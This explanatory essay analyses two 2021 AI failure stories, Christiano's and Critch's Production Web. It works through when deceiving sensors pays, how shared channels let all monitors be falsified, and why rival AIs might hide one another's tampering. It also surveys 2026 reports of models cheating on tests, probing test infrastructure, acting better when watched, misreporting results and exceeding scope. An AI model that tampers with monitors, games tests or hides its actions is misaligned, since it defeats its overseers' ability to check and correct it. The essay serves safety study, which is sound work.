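# Automated economies and fooled sensors in the AI failure stories of 2021

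## The two stories and the automated economies they describe

In the spring of 2021, two researchers in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence could do grave harm and how to prevent it, each published a story in which humanity loses control of the world. In both, people lose control of an economy in which AI systems run the factories, investment funds and supply chains and deal mostly with one another. Eventually nobody can follow what the systems are doing or why. In one of the stories, people keep monitoring this economy through cameras, audits and account balances until the AI systems take control of those instruments too. That December, that story's author and two colleagues presented this difficulty as a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows when the sensors mislead.

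Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published first, posting *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about catastrophic AI risk takes place. Most of the stories in the post are versions of one plot about a network of automated companies, which Critch named the Production Web. The post included several concrete scenarios of extinction, while an earlier essay of his, which urged researchers to study many AI systems acting at once, had none.

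Paul Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on 7 April. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he found similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP that December, Christiano worked at the Alignment Research Center and had previously run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI.

Both plots have earlier versions. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined a maker of car batteries that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software. An automated fund then buys the company, which ends up making batteries for trucks that haul raw materials to other automated firms. Each step increases profits, but by the end the business serves no human purpose.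 Critch credits Alexander with the idea. Christiano developed his story from his own *What failure looks like* (March 2019), which argued that machine learning, in which programs improve by trial and error on data, would make society far better at reaching goals it can measure than goals it can't. Companies would keep reporting profits and police forces would keep reporting less crime, while those figures became less and less connected to anything people wanted. States that tried to slow this process would fall behind economically and militarily. The 2021 story mostly leaves out the second half of the 2019 essay, which is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake.

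### Rewards, proxies and intentions

Christiano's plot depends on how engineers train AI systems. Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described the training procedure in a talk set in the same automated world. A large neural network, the policy, proposes an action. People carry out the action, measure the results and decide how much they like them, and that judgement is the reward. They then adjust the network so that its proposals earn more reward on average, and repeat the process. After enough rounds, the network may be doing something like comparing many possible actions and picking whichever will earn the most reward.

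Training favours actions with a high expected reward, and the reward is the score people give to what the cameras and accounts show. Two very different states of the world that produce the same readings therefore earn the same reward. The readings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Christiano's 2019 essay lists several proxies alongside what they stand in for, such as reported crimes and actual crime, or wealth on paper and effective control over resources. The two usually move together, but a learner that can search an enormous space of strategies is likely to find cases where they don't.

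In an outer alignment failure, a system pursues the goal it was trained to pursue, but that goal differs from what its designers wanted. For example, a city that trains its defence system on camera footage of safe streets might get a system that works to produce such footage even if the streets are unsafe. In an inner alignment failure, the system instead learns some other goal that happened to score well during training. Christiano put "(outer)" in his title because the inner problem turns out to be surprisingly small in his story.

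The property Christiano cares about most is intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he called an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns motives, not competence. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. It could also overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI by accident, and still count as aligned. Nor does the definition address which goals are right. Christiano admitted that it was extremely imprecise, and that "what H wants" was even more of a problem than "trying".

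He also assumes that AI is built to a particular design, which he calls the "unaligned benchmark". Roughly, one learned component predicts what a system will observe after a given series of actions, and another predicts the score a person would give to those actions and observations. A search procedure then looks for the series with the highest predicted score. Christiano treats this design as something safe AI has to compete with. The worse a safe system performs by comparison, the more competition will push everyone to give up on safety and accept the risk. He thought the story would still hold for many variants of the design, including some with almost no learning.

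"Multipolar", in Critch's title, is jargon from writing about AI futures. A unipolar scenario has one AI-enabled superpower, and a multipolar scenario has several. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a forum glossary entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines the term more loosely, as a scenario where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and refers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano's story is also multipolar by the looser definition, though he doesn't use the word.

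### Christiano's boom

The story opens with an economic boom that people can still follow. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It designs new factories and their robots, helps write code, and steers investment using forecasts and audits from other AI systems. AI systems also design and test their successors, automated finance pays for computing clusters, robots build the clusters, and new chip plants appear at unprecedented speed. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they see the huge solar farms and want a share. Defence contractors design drones with AI, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide what to buy. Everyone expects software to manage the drones in battle too, because people won't be able to follow a fight between automated forces.

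Then the people whose job is to check the work can no longer keep up with it. Until now engineers could train a system to produce factory designs that looked good to an expert, but the expert can no longer tell what the robots in the factory are doing, or whether a design sacrifices too much robustness to cut costs. The case for an investment depends on claims about where the whole economy will be in six months, and even the claims people recognise are opaque predictions about things like the price of electricity. Nobody can picture a war in which each side is trying to shoot down billions of drones and cut the other's communications.

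So people judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that customers like the products, that American cities stay safe in elaborate war games, and that the numbers in their accounts go up. The plot depends on this step, which people can take without being lazy or stupid. In the 2023 talk, Christiano compared it to selecting an organism by how well it does, without asking how it makes its decisions. The less people understand a domain, the more sense it makes to do what the AI proposes and see what happens. Early on, judging by results lets some frauds through. People respond with longer and stricter checks, and systems trained under those checks eventually seize the sensors.

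Meanwhile, automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories. New industrial centres in thinly populated regions supply construction that is several steps removed from any human use. Automated research produces machines that people can test but whose workings they mostly can't explain, and academic fields stop contributing to industry and study what the AI has designed instead. Even the people in charge of the army no longer understand it. Human chief executives decide how to delegate, and sound well informed because AI assistants give them their talking points. In some industries the rules don't change and firms work around them. In others officials are corrupt, or adopt whatever policies AI-assisted lobbyists bring them.

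Many people in the story find this frightening, and for a good while they could still stop, since they know enough to scrap the new factories or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. Rivalry between the United States and China makes stopping risky. Early in the boom, the American defence establishment has no idea what a war would look like, but it believes that being even a few years behind could mean national irrelevance, so its top priority is to keep the boom going as fast at home as in China. Later, AI systems can make good forecasts of what would happen to a country that stopped on its own.

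Competitiveness also shapes safety rules. At one point drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. Governments deal with this through extensive surveillance and record-keeping, along with treaties against the worst offences. They can tell whether a proposed rule would hurt competitiveness, and they strongly prefer rules that don't, but they don't understand how the rules work. They know the treaties have some effect because nobody seems to be dying.

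Life gets better, which makes it hard to say what the harm is. People have beautiful new homes and great products, and they are healthier and better educated. Christiano remarks that by 2020 most people had already grown numb to not understanding most of what happens around them. In the 2023 talk, he said he couldn't explain an Amazon warehouse if someone showed him one, but he trusts that somebody had reasons for arranging it that way. He doesn't consider this bad in itself. Even his optimistic futures reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all acted together. In the bad future, however, no person understands the warehouse anymore, and the systems that do understand it are trying to maximize a score.

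Filan asked Christiano why people couldn't simply take the work back. First, Christiano said, if AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people have nothing comparable to delegate to instead, and opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. Second, in a world of 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, people may discover that things have been going badly only when AI systems already control whatever people would have used to replace them. He didn't expect much of a fight, at least by default. He pictured someone who is enormously rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens and nobody can be held to account.

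### The Production Web

Critch's story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants" that read a company's cash flows, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle conflicts between colleagues. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers at various levels and sometimes chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind.

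The companies that automate most can close deals faster, and they start trading with each other. In Critch's story, this begins in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything given materials, electricity, a site and some 3D printers. These sectors are well chosen, since together they cover most of what a factory needs to build another factory. In time, this web of companies can operate with no input from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering version of the assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with very generous retirement packages.

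Human-run banks are too slow for the pace of the Production Web's deals, so its companies switch to purely digital currencies, and people lose sight of the web. Regulators want to know how the companies can produce so much so cheaply, but without transactions in human currencies there is no paper trail, and they learn little from an audit. American antitrust policy doesn't help either, because it relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which courts ask whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, for example through higher prices. The Production Web sells people many goods at very low prices, so nobody can show harm by that test. The companies' own boards can't work out whether they are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

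Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep humans content, and less and less of what they make goes to humans. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, until people can't survive.

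Critch then retells this story, version 1a, with the roles given to different actors. In version 1b, coding assistants replace the engineers first and the managers later. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too, or decline in importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find no way to carry one out short of civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them. The story ends the same way each time, which is why Critch tells it more than once. He sees competitive pressure to produce as a robust agent-agnostic process, one that keeps going whichever agents carry out its steps.

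Version 1d is much faster and centres on decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, rather than ordinary companies. DAOs are businesses that run as code and settle their deals through self-executing contracts. Developers build them with open-source bargaining software that a fictional firm releases to promote its new digital currency. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. In the second half of the year, one wealthy DAO hires roughly 100,000 carpenters, almost a tenth of the world's supply. With help from robots, they build 10,000 free houses a day, then 100,000. Homeowners who might object to falling prices receive cars and yachts. In the second year, three DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. If none ran out, one factory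 would become about 60 million in ten days. Critch took no position on how fast this could really happen, and the figures are best read as making the plot concrete.

Alexander had seen a difficulty with economies like these. Companies form to sell to people, or to other companies that sell to people, so it isn't obvious how an economy with no human customers would start. He could imagine a closed loop in which one firm turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and the two trade until they have covered the universe with both. But he couldn't see why anyone would pay to set up such a loop, and concluded that it would have to form by accident. Critch's plot depends less on chance, because his companies sell to people from the start and for most of the story. But their real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training on productive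 business practice, and nothing in those objectives requires a human buyer once the companies can supply each other.

Another weakness is that everyone in these stories adopts the efficient option so quickly. One reader, whose forum review of Critch's post was otherwise full of praise, called this the main flaw, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. The objection seems right about the pace of change but weaker against its direction, because Critch needs the slower institutions to fall behind only eventually, and says so about banks and governments. To prevent the story's outcome entirely, the inefficiency would have to be permanent or shared by every country that matters.

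### The two plots side by side

| | Christiano | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | AI systems in firms, regulators, police forces and rival militaries | Automated companies that trade with one another; also automated banks (1c) or DAOs (1d) |
| What people can still observe | Good results: profits, popular products, safe cities, clean audits | Cheap goods and growing output, little of the companies' dealings, and in the end the danger itself |
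| Why nobody stops | A country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant, and life keeps improving | Firms and countries that hold back lose ground, the law finds no harm, and people come to depend on the web |
| How it ends | Machines seize the sensors; people are dead or powerless and every report is good | Machines use up what people need to live |

Sensor tampering, which means changing what instruments show without bringing about the state they should indicate, is central only to Christiano's story. In version 1a, nobody has to forge anything because the records an auditor would need stop existing. Version 1c restores detailed reporting, but people still die out. In version 1d, the DAOs delay opposition by slanting the news through sites they secretly run. People still live to realize what is happening and regret it, but by then they can't act on what they know. In Christiano's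 story, people catch frauds early on and hear many warnings later, but they lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones, and the final breakdown does not appear in any of their reports.

### How seriously Christiano meant it

Christiano attached more warnings to his story than Critch did. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He guessed that the story sat at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes. If the three were independent, the chance of a world that extreme on all of them would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125. They surely aren't independent, because harder alignment makes bad outcomes more likely, so this range isn't his estimate. It does give a sense of how far he was from offering a forecast. He was much more worried about misaligned AI in general than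 about this one route to disaster. He told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Probably the most important assumption in Christiano's story is that the systems generalise "correctly", meaning that in situations far from their training they keep trying to make things look good to a somewhat augmented human judge. He names two alternatives. A system might instead care about the scores recorded for its own copy, so it would need to seize only the hardware it runs on. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well in training to gain power for later, so it could leave the sensors alone and just make sure that nobody can take its resources back. In either case, he would usually expect the failure to come earlier and extra sensors to help much less. He expected some researchers, for instance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,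 to find his version "super implausible" for this reason. He told it anyway, partly because outer alignment was what he cared about and partly because he thought the same failures would contribute to treacherous failures.

Christiano put the time from a "kind-of-weird" world to runaway technological change at somewhere between 3 and 30 years, depending a lot on what counts as weird. He centred the story on about 3 years, which felt a bit fast to him. A slower version would be much less frightening, mainly because people would have longer to solve the problem. In the interview with Filan, his best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. He reasoned that the cost of running a given AI system halves in something like a year, which matters far more once AI does most of the world's work than while it does little of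 it. He thought his estimate was longer than most people who worry about alignment would have given, and said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, might well say one month.

He also doubted that any real society would be so competent and unified. He could easily imagine messier stories in which AI systems commit fraud and steal from people on a wide scale, and the mechanisms for correcting them collapse much sooner. In a world like this, powerful AI assistants would be putting a huge amount of work into alignment, and the story's large omission is how that work goes. He wrote only that there was a reasonable chance the problem isn't very tractable, so events could run this way despite the effort.

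## How repeated corrections teach systems to satisfy the sensors

When AI systems first commit fraud in Christiano's story, people investigate each case, punish it and close the gap that allowed it, and each time this works. But every correction changes the score a system gets when somebody finds a problem, so over many rounds the systems learn to avoid having problems found.

### Three early frauds and their fixes

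In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fund that pays earlier investors out of later investors' deposits. The balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw the money and can't. Regulators eventually shut the fund down, but by then people with bad AI advisers have lost a lot. Elsewhere, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports great fourth-quarter results with no revenue behind them. In a war game, the drones defending a city let the other side take it, as long as corrupted communications make the city look safe from outside.

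Each system could predict that its owner will be unhappy to learn the truth some months later. But the adviser's reward depends on the account balance, the factory's on the audit and the drones' on reports from the city, and all of these arrive before the owners learn the truth. The war game is the most ominous case because it contains the story's ending on a small scale: sensor tampering, an opponent that gains by helping with it, and a city whose real condition doesn't affect the score.

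Christiano says that these problems aren't hard to fix. The adviser's training now includes a big penalty if the client eventually discovers a fraud. By this time, models have enough data about fraud to understand the idea and to plan actions that people won't eventually recognise as fraud. Those actions include honest investments, but also frauds that nobody ever uncovers. When someone corrects an audit, the factory's score is based on the corrected figures, minus a penalty. The army no longer relies on the city's own communications alone and also checks satellites and other indicators.

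People then harden the whole system by auditing the auditors and having AI systems forecast the readings of a huge number of sensors, so that anything odd stands out. If someone threatens an auditor, the office cameras or the recorded email will show it, and if someone interferes with the link to one camera, a hundred others will capture it. Later, when rules for tracing drone attacks come in, harm to people starts to lower the reward of every AI system in the world, through mechanisms that other AI systems build and maintain. Everyone still remembers that a sloppily trained system will immediately betray its user for a good training reward, and nobody deploys such systems anymore.

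### What the penalties teach

Penalising a system for discovered fraud could teach it not to defraud people, or only not to do anything that people will later recognise as fraud. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour when a fraud would eventually be discovered, but not when it would stay hidden. In those cases training favours fraud, because an undetected Ponzi scheme earns the adviser more than an honest portfolio does. The more frauds get past investigators, the more strongly training pushes in this direction. A model might still learn plain honesty if that is the easier habit to learn from its examples, but the story assumes that it doesn't.

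The penalties also change how far ahead the systems plan. A factory manager scored only on this quarter's accounts gains nothing by controlling what an auditor will see next year, but one judged in hindsight, by how its results look after later audits and corrections, does. So the fix that makes short-lived fraud unprofitable also gives the system an incentive to influence next year's records, cameras and investigators. Christiano notes this risk among his assumptions, where he supposes that machine learning works well enough over long horizons that firms have to use it to stay competitive, and that a model trained this way can learn instrumental plans, meaning plans to get something now because it will be useful later. Gaining influence over a sensor network would be an obvious plan of this kind.

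Extending the review period helps only up to a point. A twelve-month review catches a scheme that collapses after six months, which a three-month review would miss, but it still passes a scheme that holds together for eighteen months. A five-year review would catch that one too, but this economy changes so fast that systems would be learning about factories that no longer exist.

### How many sensors it takes

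Christiano gives no numbers, so here is an invented example. Suppose an AI system can choose between an honest plan, which scores 6, and a false one, which scores 10 if nobody discovers the deception and −20 if somebody does. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the false plan scores on average

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*.

This is more than 6 whenever *p* is below 4/30, or about 13%. Below that chance of discovery, deception pays.

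If each of *n* sensors independently catches the deception with probability *q*, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Sensors | Chance that each catches it | Chance of discovery | Average score of the false plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.6 |
| 28 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 6.1 |
| 29 | 0.5% | 13.5% | 5.9 |
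| Any number, all on a channel the system controls | any | 0% | 10 |

Three sensors are enough if each catches a deception 5% of the time. If the system then finds a deception that is ten times harder to spot, so that each sensor catches it only 0.5% of the time, 29 are needed. That might still be quite affordable, since the number of sensors needed is roughly inversely proportional to the catch rate, and a society that gets richer every month could keep buying them for a long while. Christiano's society is at about this point in the middle of the story, and its confidence then isn't foolish.

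The last row is different because the calculation above relies on the sensors failing independently. If they share a network or database, a system that controls it can falsify every reading at once, whether there are 29 sensors or 29,000. The hundred cameras in the story are a real protection only while each has its own route to the people watching.

An attempt to take over a channel can also fail. If the sensors would certainly expose the deception after a failed takeover, then with these scores deception is worthwhile only if the takeover has more than about an 87% chance of success. Good sensors would therefore deter clumsy tampering for a long time, and a system that weighs its chances would leave them alone until it was nearly sure of success. That fits a story in which petty fraud comes early, followed by a long calm and then large-scale tampering.

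If the penalty for discovery is 190 instead of 20, deception no longer scores higher than honesty once the chance of discovery reaches 2%, and five of the weak sensors are enough to reach that. But sensors also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag the honest plan 5% of the time, its average score drops from 6 to −3.8, so even an honest system would score higher if the sensors raised no alarms. A harsher penalty also has no effect on a deception that has no chance of being discovered.

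The system in the example chooses the best-scoring behaviour more consistently than any trained network is likely to. A real model might have learned a general aversion to fraud that holds even when fraud would score better, or a habit of cheating in one particular way that persists even when it scores worse. The arithmetic shows which behaviour the scoring favours, and training tends to produce that behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

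### Machines take over the instruments

As the economy grows, AI systems take over building and maintaining sensors. In his later talk, Christiano pointed out that a person who deploys an AI system today often has to understand it quite well, but that people are likely to automate this work too, both understanding a domain and applying AI to it. In the story, monitoring is automated in the same way. The communications network that records the data is mostly new and built by machines, which also design and install the sensors. AI systems run the checks that should stop anyone from assembling a private army, but their only real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. People can only tell whether a factory is making widgets or weapons by asking another AI system, and by now training has shaped that system's answers to prevent trouble too.

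Most of the story depends on Christiano's argument that building better sensors is not enough. People can use the sensors they have to develop new ones, or to design protections for them, but "all of them must optimize some metric we can already measure".

To train a machine to design a better camera, people have to score its designs, either by understanding them or by measuring results, such as how well a camera's readings agree with those of other instruments, how many staged break-ins it catches, or how few complaints come in afterwards. But if they score by results, a safe city and a conquered city with forged feeds get the same score when every existing instrument reads the same in both. A new camera that could tell the two cities apart would earn nothing extra, so training would produce one only by luck. Such a camera could even lower the machine's score if points are lost whenever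 problems are discovered, because it would reveal problems that the other instruments miss.

People have built instruments that revealed things no earlier instrument could, so this claim may seem too strong. But they could usually explain why a new instrument should work, and check it on cases they could also observe some other way. Christiano allows for this kind of scoring by understanding. In the story, sensors do improve when people recognise a good new idea, think a problem through before it happens, or tell a real warning from a bogus one. But human insight was always fairly slow, and by the end it is hopelessly slow compared with the automated world.

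A more practical reply is to use rare, expensive inspections as the standard. People could take apart one factory in a thousand and train cheap sensors to predict what inspectors would find in the rest. This would be a real improvement, and a society as competent as the one in Christiano's story would surely try it. But it makes the cheap sensors only as good as the best inspection, and in the story people no longer learn much from the best inspection. They dismantle a factory and find huge quantities of robots and components they don't understand. They can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. Christiano and his co-authors chose not to rely on extra sensors when they wrote up the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that December.

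### The seizure

For a long time, the monitoring works against everything it can detect. If a machine tried to grab power in a way that would end in a visible disaster, other systems would forecast the disaster and people would stop the machine. Christiano assumes that his society does this so well that there is basically no chance of a catastrophe on camera, which leaves only catastrophes that don't show up in any report.

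When the breakdown comes, it affects every layer of the monitoring. Machines plant security vulnerabilities in some sensors, disrupt communications, and physically destroy other sensors, moving too fast for anyone to detect them easily. They seize datacentres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill the people who try to intervene, and all the machines end up with a perfect score.

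Even systems that people already rate highly have a reason to do this. In the invented example, an honest plan still scores only 6, and somebody may later decide that something was wrong with it. A system that controls the record gets 10 every time, without the risk of correction. People are in danger for the same reason, even though nothing in the scoring is directed against them, because a person who could repair a camera or reopen an old audit could still lower the score.

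The end doesn't surprise experts in the story. There was no single event they could have avoided had they known about it, and for years the watchdogs had been raising alarms that nobody could assess. Christiano's brief description makes it easy to miss a demanding requirement, which is that the seizure has to reach nearly all the instruments quickly. Any camera that keeps working will record what happens to the others, and a partial seizure would be the kind of visible trouble everybody has spent years training systems to avoid.

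### What current models do with tests

The loop starts with systems that satisfy a measurement instead of doing their task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and there is now plenty of evidence for it. The term covers several behaviours, including exploiting weak tests, interfering with the test environment and neglecting whatever nobody measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of testing failures, argues against combining them into one rate.

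Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, came across the behaviour while looking for hard programming tasks. In this kind of task, a model gets a copy of a real software project from before somebody fixed a bug, and has to produce the fix. Carelessly prepared copies sometimes still contain the later fix, so a model can find the answer without working it out. Gui removed every trace of the fix, cut off the network, made the files read-only, and ran nine models three times each on 20 tasks from three large open-source projects. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, though none broke out of the sandbox. A model would typically begin with an honest attempt and, when that stalled, search the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk.

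Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the study shows that the habit is common among models but gives little evidence of how often it appears in ordinary work. Attempts were rare on easy problems. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, models cheated far more on ambiguous problems, where the tests reject some arguably correct solutions. Cheating seems most common where honest work is least likely to score, as Christiano's account of training would predict. Gui thinks the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. If so, it is a small version of the Ponzi scheme, a trick that earned a reward because nobody noticed it. But Gui infers this origin from the models' behaviour, without a record of how their developers trained them.

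*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested something closer to the correction step. It ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, each under three sets of instructions, and auditors read all 1,518 records. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and all but one model cheated. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark, so much of it can go unnoticed unless every record is read. Progressively sterner warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the sternest warning, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches for published solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

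That last result looks a lot like Christiano's loop, in which a correction reduces the behaviour and pushes the rest elsewhere. But these were instructions given at the time of the test, whereas the story's corrections change how a system is inclined to act. Corrections also don't always displace the problem. According to *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of one model's safety documents, the AI company Anthropic found that the model was exploiting a loophole in a policy, and the behaviour disappeared once the policy's intent was spelled out. Instructions can also have opposite effects on different models. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers tests on impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. On tasks that involved operating a computer, telling Mythos Preview not to cheat reduced its cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%,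 but the rate for the older Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Changes over several generations of models are better evidence about training, and some of them are encouraging. *EvilGenie* found that cheating fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. In December 2026 the safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This gap suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they work on it. But a model with a low rate isn't necessarily honest everywhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which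 tested models on 21 games containing deliberate loopholes, found that a model's cheating in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another.

People in the middle of Christiano's story would also see falling rates of misbehaviour. A lower rate could mean that the models have become more honest or that they have become better at telling which situations people check. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) tried to separate these explanations with a small experiment. peralice took a test environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the environment measures agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Fable 5.2 had looked almost unbelievably honest on a wider set of such tests,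 but a closer look at some flagged cases showed that it had misreported the numbers its own code used. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system.

The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still bears more directly on the loop than the headline rates do, because it suggests that at least one model behaves better when it has reason to think people are measuring its behaviour. Anthropic's own tests point the same way, though less clearly. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators reading the internal state of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model's behaviour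 better or worse, or by how much.

There is very little evidence for the later steps, in which systems plan years ahead and tamper together with the instruments people rely on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, always to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight. But monitoring can miss such behaviour, and the same document rates the model among the most capable yet tested at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

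The more dramatic incidents of 2026 went further than any benchmark, but they were still about passing a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a British government exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In July, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Because several agents took part, this comes closer to the seizure than a single model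 searching a disk. But they were after the answers to one test, and people found out. The systems did not take over the records people would later use to judge them in either case.

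## Why rival systems would not expose the deception

The seizure at the end of Christiano's story has to reach almost every camera, although rival companies and countries own the AI systems that monitor them. In the comments on the story, one reader asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a huge reward by reporting the preparations. This is probably the best objection anyone raised there. A plot that size has many participants, and one of them could ruin it by telling people early enough. The society in the story would also gladly pay for the tip.

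Another reader asked why the AI systems all seemed to be on the same team. Christiano replied that they aren't, and that they fight all the time, mostly in dull ways. For example, the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King compete for customers. But if many systems do better when people are deluded, he expected them to bring that about. He had no strong view on whether they would explicitly coordinate.

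The burger chains show how rivals could come to share an interest in hiding the deception. A customer who buys lunch at one chain doesn't buy it at the other, so the two systems compete for real sales. But each system is scored on recorded sales, and forged records can show high sales for both. A system that exposed its rival's forgery might win some customers, but it would also prompt an audit of its own records. The shared interest is weaker when a single trusted ledger scores both systems by market share, because they can't both have most of the market.

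The systems may not need to exchange messages either. In the story, the machines that build sensor networks insert vulnerabilities for attackers who will "cooperate" by avoiding any appearance of trouble. This requires only that the builders predict such attackers will come and that the attackers find the vulnerabilities.

Christiano said that his assumption about "correct" generalisation makes it easier for the systems to cooperate in hiding the deception. If they all aim for good-looking records, more outcomes satisfy all of them. Systems with unrelated goals would have less in common, so an inspector among them might have more reason to expose the others, though Christiano expected such systems to turn on people earlier.

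### A plan that nobody can show to be bad

Christiano argues that an inspector would not expose the plot because it couldn't collect the reward for doing so. If it could demonstrate the plot in terms people understand, rivalry between AI systems would hardly matter, because people would already have trained some systems to explain risks to them. So a plan that gets as far as the seizure must not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch.

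He suggested that the plan might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or interactions between computer systems that people can't work out. It might also involve new AI systems, designed by other AI systems, that people can constrain only by looking at forecasts of what they will do. An inspector could perhaps foresee the plan's outcome through intuition that people can't follow, while the simulation or experiment that would settle the matter is far too expensive to run.

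This argument identifies which plots would survive inspection, but it doesn't establish that any would. An inspector could warn people without explaining the whole plan, by feeding one camera a false picture and letting them see the result on their own screens. Anyone could check that warning, however strange the rest of the plan was, and the people in the story would fix the camera as they fixed every earlier gap. The seizure would work only if nobody could demonstrate the remaining vulnerabilities this way, or if there were too many for people to deal with.

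Christiano called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default view. He expected events to eventually become incomprehensible in the ways the story requires. But he thought AI systems would more likely have enough time first to solve alignment, or to help people move to some new world order.

### Why warnings lose their value

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, watchdogs can for a time explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people make real changes in response. But a model trained to find scary stories will find some whether or not anything is wrong, so some warnings are bogus from the start, and people gradually lose the ability to pick out the real ones. When they investigate a claim, some AI auditors tell them there is no problem. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always say there is a problem but that they can't demonstrate it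 in a way people would understand.

Suppose people think there is a 1% chance that a factory is making weapons, and a watchdog raises the alarm at 90% of weapons factories and 5% of innocent ones. Its alarm is useful because it raises the chance to about 15%. If the watchdog instead raises the alarm at every factory, the chance stays at 1%. It also stays at 1% if an auditor that clears every factory clears this one. Consulting both doesn't help, because people know both answers in advance.

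Training can push watchdog systems into this state. People can reward true warnings and penalize false alarms only while they can check which warnings are true. Once they can no longer check, they can only reward a warning for how convincing it sounds, or an auditor for how little trouble it reports.

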